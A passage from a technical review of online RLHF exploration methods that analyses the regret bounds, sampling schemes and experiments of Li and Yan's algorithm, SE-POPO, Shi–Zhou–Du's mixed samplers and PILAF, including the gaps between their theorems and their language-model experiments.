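(log-likelihood of r_t − log-likelihood of r)/α_t + E_{π_t}[r_t − r] − E_{π_{t−1}}[r_t − r].

The last two terms together are the error in the estimated reward difference between π_t and π_{t−1}, and round t compares one response from each. For VPO, the last average would be over responses from π_cal, which may never appear in the comparisons.

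Saturation still has to be dealt with. Li and Yan's answer is that a policy fitted to comparisons between a very good response and a very bad one seldom generates the bad one, so an error in its reward costs little. Let ρ be the probability of the worse response under π_ref divided by that of the better one. After N comparisons of the two, the learner's estimate of the chance that the worse one wins is at most about αR_max/N in the saturated case. The policy's odds depend on reward differences divided by β, so the relative weight of the worse response is at most about ρ(αR_max/N)^(1/β). Over T rounds, the pair can therefore come up only about

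N ≈ Tρ(αR_max/N)^(1/β), or N ≈ (Tρ)^(β/(β+1)) (αR_max)^(1/(β+1)),

times. The exponential factor is gone. A larger α increases this term but reduces the cost of fitting noise in the labels, which is proportional to T/α. Letting α grow like T^(1/(β+2)) balances the two, and both then grow like T^((β+1)/(β+2)).

The resulting bound is

Regret(T) ≤ (τ + κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, R_max and log T,

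where A is the number of possible responses. The constants τ and κ describe how well π_ref agrees with the labeller: if one response's odds of beating another are at least τ, then π_ref gives the better one at least 1/κ of the probability of the worse one. The κ in Example 2 plays the same part.

| KL strength β | Regret grows like | Extra rounds needed to cut the average shortfall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
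| Close to 0 | T^0.5 | 100 times as many |
| 0.1 | T^0.524 | 126 times as many |
| 1 | T^0.667 | 1,000 times as many |

Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind, but they leave open whether their exponent is the best possible. They describe the algorithm as the first for online RLHF whose regret is polynomial in all the model's parameters. For plain reward, Chen and colleagues, whose work they do not discuss, also avoid the exponential in R_max.

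The advantage over (π_t, π_ref) is clearest at small β. With κ = 10,000, the factor κ^β is about 2.5 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the value used above for Example 2, it is 10,000, which is no better than the linear dependence on κ that Li and Yan criticise in the older scheme. The factor is this large partly because the proof simplifies the bound. An earlier line has a factor of at most κ^(β/(β+1)), which is 100 at β = 1.

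### A guarantee for unrelated responses

The theorem covers only a multi-armed bandit, which has a single prompt and an unrelated reward for each response. Learning about one response doesn't help the learner judge another, so the bound grows with A. The main theorem contains factors of A², and the polynomial in the simplified version includes an A³ that isn't written out.

These factors matter even for three responses. In Example 1, with unknown constants set to 1, the simplified bound falls below the trivial limit of one unit of regret per round only after about 300 million rounds, whereas VPO's failure lasts for 11,000 rounds. At that scale, the case for the new algorithm rests on tracing its steps, as above, because the theorem does not yet guarantee anything. If a prompt had 1,000 possible responses, the A²√T term alone would exceed the trivial limit for about 30 trillion rounds.

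The prescribed bonus strength is also impractical for text. The theorem requires α_t to exceed A log T, which is about 28 for three responses and 10,000 rounds. For a million possible responses it is about 9 million, and a bonus that strong would outweigh the evidence from 10,000 labels. Anyone applying the idea to a language model would have to choose α by trial and error, and the theorem would not cover that choice.

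Li and Yan report no experiments, not even a simulation of their two examples, and name the extension to many prompts as future work. The November 2026 textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, whose authors include Li, Yan and Yuejie Chi, one of the creators of VPO, rewrites the remedy as a loss on the policy:

L(π) + α_t β E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_t.

This is VPO's loss with a moving calibration policy, and a programmer could add it to an existing DPO pipeline. The textbook still states the regret bound only for bandits.

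The XPO and SELM experiments already used half of the remedy in this form, since they computed their bonuses on responses from the current policy. They did not adopt the other half, which is to compare successive policies while keeping all the earlier labels. If each update starts from π_t, the textbook's bonus has zero initial gradient, as theirs does.

### From three responses to a language model

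Example 1 seems unlike the published experiments. It requires a calibration policy that already favours the best response, whereas Cen and colleagues used losing responses in their summarisation experiment. It also depends on one unlucky first pair. With five pairs in the first round instead of one, the chance that none contains *a* falls from 44% to 1.7%, and language-model experiments often use thousands of pairs. Most importantly, a single update must produce a policy that almost never generates *a*. Exact optimisation does that, but a few gradient steps would change the policy much less.

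The conditions of Example 2 are easier to imagine, since the reference policy's responses should lose more often as training succeeds. How often they lose depends on the reward gap. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment with opponents from π_ref, training raised the average reward by 2.4. If those rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a typical trained response beats a typical reference response about 92% of the time. Comparisons at that gap are still informative, whereas the gaps in Example 2 are 8 and 10. But the gap can be much wider than average on some prompts, such as hard questions that a weak reference model almost never answers correctly.

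Neither example includes generalisation, but a real language model learns to distinguish *a* from *b* on one prompt largely from comparisons on other prompts, where the opponents may be stronger. The XPO experiments had nothing like ten thousand rounds on one prompt, since each round had roughly one pair for each of 20,000 prompts. Shared weights can also spread a mistake from one prompt to others. If weak opponents hide the same kind of difference on every prompt, training on more prompts will not reveal it.

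Some evidence suggests that choosing comparisons by uncertainty helps at scale. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models online, using a reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to direct exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Their method also updates the model as labels arrive and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to exploration alone. The result also does not test Li and Yan's pairing of successive policies. Testing that would require comparing (π_t, π_t), (π_t, π_ref) and (π_{t−1}, π_t) with the same bonus and number of labels, preferably on prompts that the reference model rarely answers well.

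## SE-POPO: a new sampling scheme and a proof for the shortened objective

Li and Yan keep the opponent strong by drawing it from the previous round's policy. Seven months earlier, in February 2025, Chen and colleagues had posted SE-POPO, which keeps the same opponent for many rounds before replacing it. They wanted an algorithm that was both practical and provably efficient. Their code had to leave out part of the exploration bonus, so they proved a theorem for the shortened objective. But the theorem does not cover their experiments, which used a different sampling scheme and a much larger β.

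### The two loops

The inner loop is POPO (Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization). It starts from π_ref and runs for T rounds with a fixed sampler, π_sam. In each round, π_t generates one response and π_sam the other, and the labeller compares them. The learner then fits π_{t+1} to all the comparisons from the run so far, with an exploration bonus. POPO outputs a mixture that picks one of the run's T policies at random.

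The outer loop, SE-POPO, runs POPO K times. The first sampler is π_ref, and the output of each run becomes the sampler for the next. Each run resets the current policy to π_ref, so only the sampler carries over.

In Li and Yan's second example, two good responses both beat the reference policy's usual answer, and comparisons with that answer cannot show which of the two is better. SE-POPO would learn to generate both in its first run. Its second run would then include comparisons between them, which would soon settle this.

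### A bonus on win probability

Earlier bonuses favour reward functions under which some policy would earn a high reward. POPO's bonus favours reward functions under which the learner's policy would often beat the sampler:

G(r) = E[σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))], with y drawn from π_r and y′ from π_sam,

where π_r is the best policy for r. The learner picks the r that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels plus αG(r).

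The sigmoid limits how much the learner can increase the bonus by inflating its reward estimates. Raising a response's estimated lead over the opponent from 5 units to 10 adds 5 to a reward-based bonus but only 0.0066 to G. G also uses the same pairs that the labeller sees, so it avoids the mismatch that leaves VPO stuck in Li and Yan's first example.

Let y⋆ be the response with the highest reward. POPO's theorem bounds the preference regret, which measures how much less often the current policy beats the sampler than y⋆ would:

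Σ E[P(y⋆ ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)] ≤ √( dT log(T/d) log(|R|/δ) ) + βT C_KL,

up to constants, with y from π_t and y′ from π_sam. Here d is the number of features in the preference model, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C_KL is the divergence of the best policy from π_ref. There is no exponential in R_max, because the labels constrain errors in win probability and the regret is itself a difference in win probability. The proof never has to divide by the slope of the sigmoid. Chen and colleagues point out that with a strong sampler such as GPT-4o, POPO alone would approach the best achievable win rate against it.

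The preprint appears to misstate the bonus strength α. It sets α to ½√( d log(T/d) / (T log(|R|/δ)) ), but the proof gives the stated bound only if α is the reciprocal of this value, which grows with T. Correcting α does not change the rate, though an implementation that follows the theorem as written would make the bonus far too weak.

### From win probability to reward

Because of saturation, a policy can have low preference regret and still earn much less reward than the best one if the sampler is weak. A lemma identifies when this cannot happen. If y is at most one unit better than the opponent y′, then

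r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [P(y⋆ ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

Under that condition, y beats the opponent at most 73% of the time. If y⋆ wins more than 80% of the time, the win probabilities of y and y⋆ differ by at least 0.05, and the inequality holds because no reward gap exceeds R_max. Otherwise, either y wins less than 45% of the time, which again leaves a difference of 0.05, or all three rewards lie close together, where the sigmoid is steep.

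The lemma applies when the sampler is good, meaning that few responses can beat it by more than one unit of reward, and the outer loop is there to produce such a sampler. An opponent ten units below the best response loses to it 99.995% of the time. A response no more than one unit above that opponent wins at most 73.1% of the time, so it adds at least 0.269 to the regret (the shortfall in win probability) whenever the policy generates it. If POPO brings the average regret down to 0.01, such responses can make up at most 3.7% of the policy's output, and the rest are more than one unit better than the opponent. Each run therefore raises the sampler by at least one unit on nearly every prompt, and about R_max runs bring it within one unit of the best response.

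The count is conservative. If every response's win probability were exactly 0.01 below the best one's, the sampler's distance from the best would shrink from 10 to 5.4 after one run, 1.2 after two and 0.06 after three.

### The bound and its assumptions

With K = ⌈R_max⌉ runs, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after about

d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ) / ε²

comparisons, ignoring constants and other logarithms. The high power comes from errors that build up across the runs. The final shortfall is about R_max³√(d/T), so each run needs about d R_max⁶/ε² rounds, and there are R_max runs.

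For ten features, R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 billion comparisons even without the factor log(|R|/δ). Li and Yan's counterexample shows that the number of comparisons the (π_t, π_ref) scheme needs can grow like e^(R_max), so SE-POPO has the better guarantee when R_max is large enough. But R_max⁷ exceeds e^(R_max) when R_max is between about 1.2 and 21, so the bound alone does not show that SE-POPO needs fewer comparisons there than the older scheme in its worst case.

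Besides realisability, the main theorem makes three assumptions. The first is that preferences are linear: every candidate gives P(y ≻ y′|x) as a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, which the paper also assumes. If rewards are linear in some features, the win probability is the sigmoid of a linear function, which is not linear in those features. For a short list of unrelated responses, one feature for each pair is enough to make preferences linear. In richer problems, a linear formula needs more features to match the sigmoid where it flattens, so d may grow with R_max. An appendix replaces d with a more general coefficient, similar to the SEC in XPO's analysis, but does not show that this coefficient stays small when R_max is large.

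The second assumption is that C_KL is "well-bounded". The best policy in plain reward always gives the best response, so C_KL is the average of log[1/π_ref(y⋆|x)]. If π_ref generates the best response once in 22,000 attempts, C_KL is 10. If the best response is one particular text of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and π_ref typically gives each token a probability of 37%, C_KL is about 300. The dependence on coverage is only logarithmic, but the logarithm is still large for long texts.

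The third is that β shrinks faster than 1/√T, because the bound on the final shortfall contains a term βR_max³C_KL. With R_max = 5 and C_KL = 10, keeping that term below 0.1 requires β ≤ 0.00008. At β = 0.00008, a one-unit difference in implicit reward corresponds to a difference of 12,500 in log-probability relative to π_ref, which no ordinary fine-tuning run would produce.

### Dropping a term

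Substituting DPO's implicit reward turns the bonus into a term in the policy alone:

α E[σ( β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] )], with y from π and y′ from π_sam.

Here y comes from the policy being trained, so computing the gradient requires new responses throughout training. These responses need no labels, but generating them takes time. Chen and colleagues found this step extremely slow on four A100 GPUs, and partly blamed a lack of efficient software for generating text during training.

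Chen and colleagues tried importance weighting, which reuses responses from π_sam and multiplies each one's contribution by π(y|x)/π_sam(y|x). The ratio is a product over the tokens in the response. If π gives each of 300 tokens 1% more probability than π_sam does, the ratio is about 20, and at 2% it is about 380. A few responses can then dominate the estimate, and they report very poor results.

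So they removed the part that involved y, which left

α E[σ( −β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] )], with y′ from π_sam.

The program can now generate all its responses before optimisation starts. Chen and colleagues write that they made this change for speed and were surprised to find later that a guarantee still holds.

### What the shortened proof costs

The identity behind XPO's bonus explains why the change can be harmless. For the best policy under r, the quantity inside the sigmoid equals the highest value that the penalised objective can reach on prompt x, minus the opponent's reward r(x,y′). The shortened bonus is therefore the chance that a response whose reward equalled this value would beat the opponent. When β is small, the value is close to the highest reward under r, and π_r nearly always generates the response that earns it. The two bonuses then almost coincide. (Without the sigmoid,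 and with π_ref as the sampler, the shortened bonus would be XPO's.)

Lemma 4.7 bounds the difference between the two bonuses by β/2 times the divergence from π_ref of the policy that always gives r's favourite response. Take β = 0.1, two responses with estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and a sampler that always generates the worse one:

| Probability of the better response under π_ref | Full bonus | Shortened bonus | Largest difference the lemma allows |
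| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.731 | 0.717 | 0.035 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.616 | 0.517 | 0.5 |

The shortened bonus gives less credit to a reward function whose favourite response is rare under π_ref. Exploration matters most for just such responses.

Theorem 4.8 uses the lemma in the regret bound. The rate in T stays the same, but C′_KL, the largest divergence that any candidate reward function can produce, replaces C_KL. The original theorem requires π_ref to give reasonable probability to the truly best response, while the new one requires this for the highest-reward response under every candidate, including candidates that are badly wrong. If some candidate gives its highest reward to a 300-token text in which each token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, C′_KL is at least about 2,070 instead of 300, and β has to be about seven times smaller to compensate.

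Both bonuses lie between 0 and 1, so the lemma gives no information once its limit exceeds 1. With a divergence of 300, that happens for any β above about 0.007.

### The algorithm in the experiments

According to Appendix H of the preprint, Chen and colleagues built on Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO code and trained the same supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller.

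| Feature | Theorem | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second response | From a sampler that stays fixed for T rounds | From the current policy, π_t |
| Outer loop | ⌈R_max⌉ intervals of many rounds each | Three rounds in all |
| KL strength | Shrinks faster than 1/√T | 0.1 |
| Data for the DPO loss | All comparisons in the interval | The current round's comparisons |
| Reference policy | The same throughout | The newly trained policy takes over after each round |
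| Bonus strength α | Constant | 0.1, then 0.05, then 0 |

The shortened objective has a proof, but the sampling scheme used in the experiments does not. When they introduce SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues contrast its sampler with keeping π_ref throughout and with updating the sampler at every step. Their experiments update it at every step. The theorem would not cover these experiments even if each round were counted as an interval of length one, because a POPO run with T = 1 returns the policy it started from.

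Three intervals would also be too few. On the prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, the average reward of SE-POPO's responses rose from −5.68 after the first round to 0.61 after the third, so at least one prompt must have two responses whose rewards differ by 6.29 or more. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the theorem requires at least seven intervals.

The condition on β concerns how it shrinks as T grows, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. But at β = 0.1, the term that the condition is meant to make negligible is more than a thousand times too large in the example above, where the limit on β was 0.00008. Replacing the reference policy helps slightly, since three perfect rounds at β = 0.1 would be equivalent to one round at 0.033.

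The proof could be extended to a setup closer to the experiments. Under the linear assumption, comparisons with different opponents all constrain the same d weights. POPO's regret bound would therefore still hold if the sampler changed every round, as long as each bonus used the policy that supplied the next round's opponents. Li and Yan's pairing of π_t with π_{t−1} meets this condition. The experiments do not quite meet it, because their bonus uses responses from π_t while the next round's opponents come from π_{t+1}. The step from win probability to reward would need a new argument, because opponents might get worse from one round to the next.

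### Results against iterative DPO and XPO

Both baselines used the same sampler and the same changes of reference policy as SE-POPO, so the three methods differed only in the bonus. These are the scores after three rounds:

| Method | Win rate, held-out training prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 | 8.28 |
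| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 | 8.39 |

The reward model that labelled the training data also judged the results in the first two columns. Chen and colleagues consider these the relevant tests because a developer would normally train and evaluate with the same labeller, and they write that public benchmarks with a different judge offer "little insight". On these tests, SE-POPO leads XPO by 0.3 and 0.6 points and DPO by about 1. Its margins are wider on the length-controlled benchmark, where it leads XPO by 1.9 points and DPO by 4.0.

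If a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, as estimated earlier for XPO's own experiments, those two margins are 1.0 and 2.2 standard errors. The tuning of α could account for a sizeable part of the second margin, the lead over DPO, even though it looks meaningful. Chen and colleagues tried five values of α for each bonus and chose the one that scored best on AlpacaEval, the benchmark in the table, while DPO had no α to tune. The best of five runs that differ only by chance scores about 1.5 points above average. This selection effect should be about equal for SE-POPO and XPO.

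SE-POPO also scored slightly above Llama 3 405B Instruct, which scored 39.30 and has about fifty times as many parameters. Most of the improvement came from the pipeline, since iterative DPO alone raised the supervised model's score from 10.20 to 36.10. DPO, XPO and SE-POPO averaged 59.0, 59.1 and 59.0 on nine academic tests, so the bonus had no noticeable effect on other abilities.

The comparison with XPO is also a weak test of the new kind of bonus. Each round starts with π equal to the reference policy, where the sigmoid has a slope of ¼. At that point, SE-POPO's bonus acts on log π(y′|x) with a weight of αβ/4, or 0.0025 in the first round, while XPO's acts on the same kind of quantity with a weight of 0.001. Near the starting point, SE-POPO is therefore XPO with a bonus 2.5 times as strong. The two methods behave differently only as the sigmoid flattens, and its slope has fallen by only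 a fifth at an implicit reward of 1 or −1. The search covered only powers of ten, so XPO never ran at 0.0025. Both bonuses also have zero expected gradient at the start of each round, for the same reason as in XPO's own experiments.

### The bonus and response length

Models trained with either bonus wrote longer answers than the DPO model. The table gives average answer lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters. The supervised model averaged 1,182.

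| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 1,645 | 2,045 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 1,674 | 2,200 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 1,797 | 2,302 | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the term that both bonuses share, which rewards the policy for lowering log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)], but they do not explain the mechanism. It may be that every stored response ends with a stop token, so lowering the response's probability also makes the policy less likely to stop there. SE-POPO's responses were longer than DPO's, and the gap grew from 152 characters to 257 while the bonus was active, then fell to 101 in the third round, when α was zero. This timing is consistent with the bonus causing the extra length.

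The term Chen and colleagues dropped for speed might have prevented this. In the full bonus, the policy's own responses enter with the opposite sign, which they expect would favour shorter answers. They could not test this because the full version was too slow to run. The proof for the shortened objective does not address length, and its closeness result applies to exact optima at small β, not to a partly trained network at β = 0.1.

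DPO alone made answers nearly twice as long as the supervised model's, so the bonus caused only a small part of the growth. But SE-POPO's leads in the first two columns of the results table are also small, and those win rates have no correction for length. If the reward model favours long answers, extra length could explain some of those leads.

### The sampler ablation

One experiment does vary the sampling scheme. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO, without a bonus, under (π_t, π_t) and under (π_t, π_ref), where π_ref is the initial model. They measured the win rate over that initial model and the average reward. The figures in the preprint are:

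| Scheme | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Reward, round 2 | Reward, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (π_t, π_t) | 86.95 | 91.24 | −3.35 | −2.63 |
| (π_t, π_ref) | 86.83 | 89.44 | −4.09 | −0.02 |

The two rewards for round 3 look swapped. In the main results, iterative DPO with both responses from π_t has an average reward of −0.02 on AlpacaEval prompts after three rounds, but this table gives that figure for the other scheme. According to the preprint's discussion, the reward distribution is fairly stable between rounds 2 and 3 under (π_t, π_ref) and changes more under (π_t, π_t), but the printed numbers show the opposite. A swap would resolve both conflicts, but this is an inference, and the published abstract of *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* gives no figures to confirm or refute it.

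With the two values swapped, the reward rises by 3.33 in the third round under (π_t, π_t) and by 1.46 under (π_t, π_ref). This supports the diagnosis that a weak opponent slows learning. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that models trained against π_ref "fail to improve any further", but their reward and win rate still rose in that round. The experiment also does not test the theorem's scheme, which keeps one sampler fixed for many rounds before replacing it with a better one.

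On the corrected figures, the schemes end 2.61 units apart in reward but only 1.8 percentage points apart in win rate. The win rate is measured against the initial model, which loses about nine in ten comparisons to either policy. Saturation therefore affects the evaluation as well as the training data, and a developer who looked only at the win rate would see little reason to prefer either sampler.

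## Deriving the sampling scheme first, then approximating it

Chen and colleagues' ablation suggests that the choice of opponent affects how fast DPO improves, but it compares only two existing schemes. Two other papers derive the best sampler for DPO, each using a different criterion. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the sampler that makes DPO converge fastest. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, look for one that makes the DPO loss push the policy in the same direction as the true objective. They arrive at nearly the same formula, which a language model can implement only approximately.

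### Convergence rates by sampler

Shi, Zhou and Du prove their rates for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response. The gradients are exact, as if the learner had unlimited labels, and rewards differ by at most 1. The rates bound the largest error in any estimated reward difference after T gradient updates:

| Sampler | Bound on the error | After 3 updates | After 5 updates |
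| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform: both responses drawn at random from the full list | 0.588^T | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Mixed, using the true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.008 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mixed, using the policy's implicit rewards | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Uniform sampling converges linearly, meaning each update multiplies the error by a constant factor. The mixed samplers converge quadratically, so each new error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. Guaranteeing an error below one in a million takes 27 updates with uniform sampling and five with either mixed sampler.

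The reason is again the shape of the sigmoid. Let z be the true reward gap between two responses and ẑ the current estimate. When the learner compares them, the average push on the policy is proportional to

σ(z) − σ(ẑ) ≈ σ′(ẑ)(z − ẑ),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The same error in reward therefore produces a weak push where the sigmoid is flat and a strong one where it is steep. If the sampler chooses each pair with probability proportional to 1/σ′(ẑ), the slope cancels and every pair pushes in proportion to its own error. A single learning rate can then remove nearly all the errors at once. What remains comes from the approximation above and is of order (z − ẑ)², hence the quadratic rate. (This is Newton's method, carried out by the sampler.)

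Sampling with these weights is simple because

1/σ′(ẑ) = 2 + e^ẑ + e^(−ẑ).

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs of responses drawn uniformly. The exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r̂) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r̂), where r̂ is the estimated reward. The sampler mixes the two kinds of pair in the right proportions.

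For example, suppose three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, have rewards of 4, 4 and 0. The learner's estimates correctly rate *a* and *b* as equal but put *c* only 3.9 units below them. This error of 0.1 changes the predicted label probability by 0.0019, whereas the same error between *a* and *b* would change it by 0.025, about 13 times as much. Under uniform sampling, the learning rate has to be low enough to keep the estimates for *a* and *b*, the more sensitive pair, from overshooting. At the best constant rate, each update removes about 19% of the error in *c*, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes more than 20 updates. The mixed sampler compares *c* with each of the others about 13 times as often as it compares *a* with *b*, so the error falls to 0.005 after one update and to 0.00001 after two.

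With only two responses, there is a single slope, and a well-chosen learning rate can compensate for it. Shi, Zhou and Du therefore use three responses to prove that uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

The example uses a wider reward range than the theorem allows. Within the theorem's range, the slope varies only between 0.197 and 0.25, so there is much less variation to correct. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a well-tuned learning rate, uniform sampling shrinks small errors to about a twelfth of their size per update, compared with 0.588 of their size in the bound. The separation between linear and quadratic convergence is real, but it matters most for wide reward gaps, which the theorem excludes.

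### Fewer updates or fewer labels

These convergence rates are per update, not per label. After five updates, the mixed sampler's error bound is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating the reward gap for an equally matched pair with a standard error that small would take about 100 trillion labels. Shi, Zhou and Du also analyse noisy gradients, and with a finite number of labels the noise soon becomes the main source of error.

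The mixed sampler's emphasis on wide gaps is less attractive when labels are scarce. A label on a pair with a gap of 4 carries about a fourteenth as much information about the gap as a label on a pair with no gap. The sampler compensates by collecting about 14 times as many labels on the wide-gap pairs, so most of its labels go where each one is least informative. This is a sensible way to even out the gradient, but it isn't designed to learn the most from a fixed number of labels.

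Optimising more in each round can also reduce the number of rounds needed. Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary on-policy DPO, with the loss fully minimised on each large batch, can converge faster than exponentially in the number of batches, and the batches need to be only a logarithmic factor larger. Slow progress per gradient step is an optimisation problem, which more steps on the same labels can also solve.

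### Mixing the outputs of two models

Sampling uniformly from all possible texts isn't useful because almost all of them are gibberish. Shi, Zhou and Du replace the uniform distribution with one based on the available models and approximate the tilted samplers by logit mixing. Logits are the scores a language model gives each candidate next token before converting them to probabilities. Multiplying powers of two models' probabilities is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of their logits, so a program can run both models in parallel and generate text from the combined logits.

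This means several steps of the proof no longer apply. The most serious loss is uniform sampling. In the tabular proof, every response appears in enough comparisons for its error to be corrected. If the pairs come from the current policy, the push on a response is proportional to how often the policy generates it. A good response that appears once in 22,000 attempts gets a push 22,000 times weaker than the policy's other terms, and the quadratic rate disappears. The proof also needs a separate parameter for each response, because its cancellation fails if correcting one response changes others, as it does in a neural network.

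The language-model experiments also used different proportions of each kind of pair than the formula sets, and one setting left out the part that corresponds to uniform sampling. That omission removes the 2 from 2 + e^ẑ + e^(−ẑ), which halves the weight of equally matched pairs and barely affects pairs with large |ẑ|. The slopes then no longer cancel, so even a tabular learner would converge only linearly.

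The runs used 10,000 prompts, three iterations and a sampling temperature of 0.7. The baselines included vanilla DPO, on-policy DPO and a hybrid scheme based on Xiong and colleagues' work. On Safe-RLHF, a preference dataset about helpful and safe answers, Shi, Zhou and Du report a margin of more than 7.4% over vanilla DPO. Much of that margin could come from training on newer responses, which on-policy DPO does too, so on-policy DPO is the better control. They tested the sampler's components separately only on bandit problems, so the language-model results show that the full method can work, but not that the slope correction is responsible.

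### PILAF: matching the gradient of the true objective

Feng and colleagues begin their derivation of PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) by observing that DPO maximises the likelihood of the labels, while the developer wants to maximise the objective J. With unlimited data and a perfect model class, maximising either leads to the same policy, but their gradients can point in different directions during training.

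Write r_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the policy's implicit reward, and for a pair of responses let Δ be the difference between the first and the second. The gradient of the true objective is

∇J = (1/2β) E[(Δr − Δr_θ) ∇Δr_θ], with both responses from π_θ.

The gradient of the DPO loss under a sampler μ, averaged over the order of the two responses, is

∇L = −E[(σ(Δr) − σ(Δr_θ)) ∇Δr_θ], with the pair from μ.

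The first contains a difference in reward and the second a difference in probability. To first order, the second is the first times σ′(Δr_θ). The two gradients therefore line up if

μ(y,y′) ∝ π_θ(y) π_θ(y′) / σ′(Δr_θ).

The same identity for 1/σ′ then splits the sampler into two parts. One part draws both responses from π_θ. The other draws one response from each of

π⁺ ∝ π_θ exp(r_θ) = π_θ^(1+β) π_ref^(−β) and π⁻ ∝ π_θ exp(−r_θ) = π_θ^(1−β) π_ref^β.

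The policy π⁻ lies between the reference policy and the current policy, and π⁺ lies beyond the current policy, farther from the reference policy. Suppose the choice is between two words, and training has raised the probability of one from 1% to 50%. At β = 0.1, that word has a probability of 61% under π⁺ and 39% under π⁻.

Feng and colleagues call the exact scheme T-PILAF. For each prompt, it uses the tilted pair (π⁺, π⁻) with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), where Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the constants that normalize π⁺ and π⁻. It also weights each prompt's loss in proportion to 1 + Z⁺Z⁻, because otherwise the gradients would align for each prompt but not when summed over prompts.

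### What gradient alignment guarantees

Theorem 4.1 of Feng and colleagues states that under T-PILAF, ∇L equals a negative constant times ∇J, plus a second-order error, so lowering the loss L raises J as long as the error is small.

The error can be large when the policy is confidently wrong. If two responses are equally good but the policy puts them 5 units apart, the true gradient needs a correction of 5, while the sampled one supplies

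(σ(5) − σ(0))/σ′(5) ≈ 74.

The formal bound on the error contains a factor of 1 + e^(2R), where R limits the size of the rewards. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a version of the theorem for the objective instead of its gradient. They warn that when the reward range is large or the policy fits the rewards poorly, the deviation can slow convergence or cause divergence.

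Even perfect alignment with ∇J gives only passive exploration, because the true gradient is almost zero for a response that π_θ almost never generates. In the first round, π_θ equals π_ref, so r_θ is zero everywhere and both tilted policies are identical to π_θ. PILAF is then ordinary on-policy sampling and would get stuck in Xie and colleagues' two-response example, as online DPO does.

A second group of results bounds the statistical error. For very large n, the final shortfall in J is at most about a constant times d/n, where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of labels. This assumes that the model class contains the true reward and that the labels determine every parameter. With 8 billion parameters and 161,000 labels, d/n is about 50,000, so the bound gives no information about the experiments.

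These theorems don't show that T-PILAF needs the fewest labels, although the paper's title calls the sampling "optimal". Suppose there are two equally good responses, and π_θ and π_ref both generate each with probability 1/2. T-PILAF then reduces to on-policy sampling, and half its pairs consist of two copies of the same response. A sampler that always compared the two different responses would need half as many labels.

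### From T-PILAF to PILAF

The version for language models, PILAF without the T, makes these changes:

| Step | T-PILAF | PILAF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tilted pairs | Depends on Z⁺Z⁻ for each prompt | One half for every prompt |
| Weight of each prompt in the loss | Proportional to 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ | Equal |
| Tilting | Applied to the probability of the whole response | Applied to each token in turn |
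| Generation | Exact draws from π⁺ and π⁻ | Unlikely tokens excluded, and a temperature of 0.7 in the iterative runs |

The first two changes come from setting Z⁺ and Z⁻ to 1. Feng and colleagues argue that exp(r_θ) stays close to 1 when β is small. A small β does not ensure this, because DPO keeps changing log(π_θ/π_ref) until β times that log-ratio reproduces the differences in reward. In their iterative experiment, the final PILAF policy has a KL divergence of 25 from the reference policy at β = 0.1, so its average implicit reward is 2.5. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution that is the same for every prompt, Z⁺ is about 16 and Z⁻ is about 0.1.

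The approximation may still be reasonable, since only the product Z⁺Z⁻ matters. Under the same assumption, this product is about 1.65, so the correct share of tilted pairs would be 62% instead of 50%. Prompts on which the implicit reward varies more would need a larger share.

The token-by-token step is harder to assess. To sample exactly from π⁺, each token's probability would also have to depend on how much the tilt would favour the responses that can follow it. PILAF ignores these continuations and mixes the logits as (1+β)h_θ − βh_ref for π⁺ and (1−β)h_θ + βh_ref for π⁻. Suppose that after one token the policy behaves exactly like the reference, and after another it has moved as far from the reference as in the calculation above. Exact sampling would then favour the second token by an additional factor of about 16, which PILAF omits. It is unknown how often real prompts come near this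 extreme.

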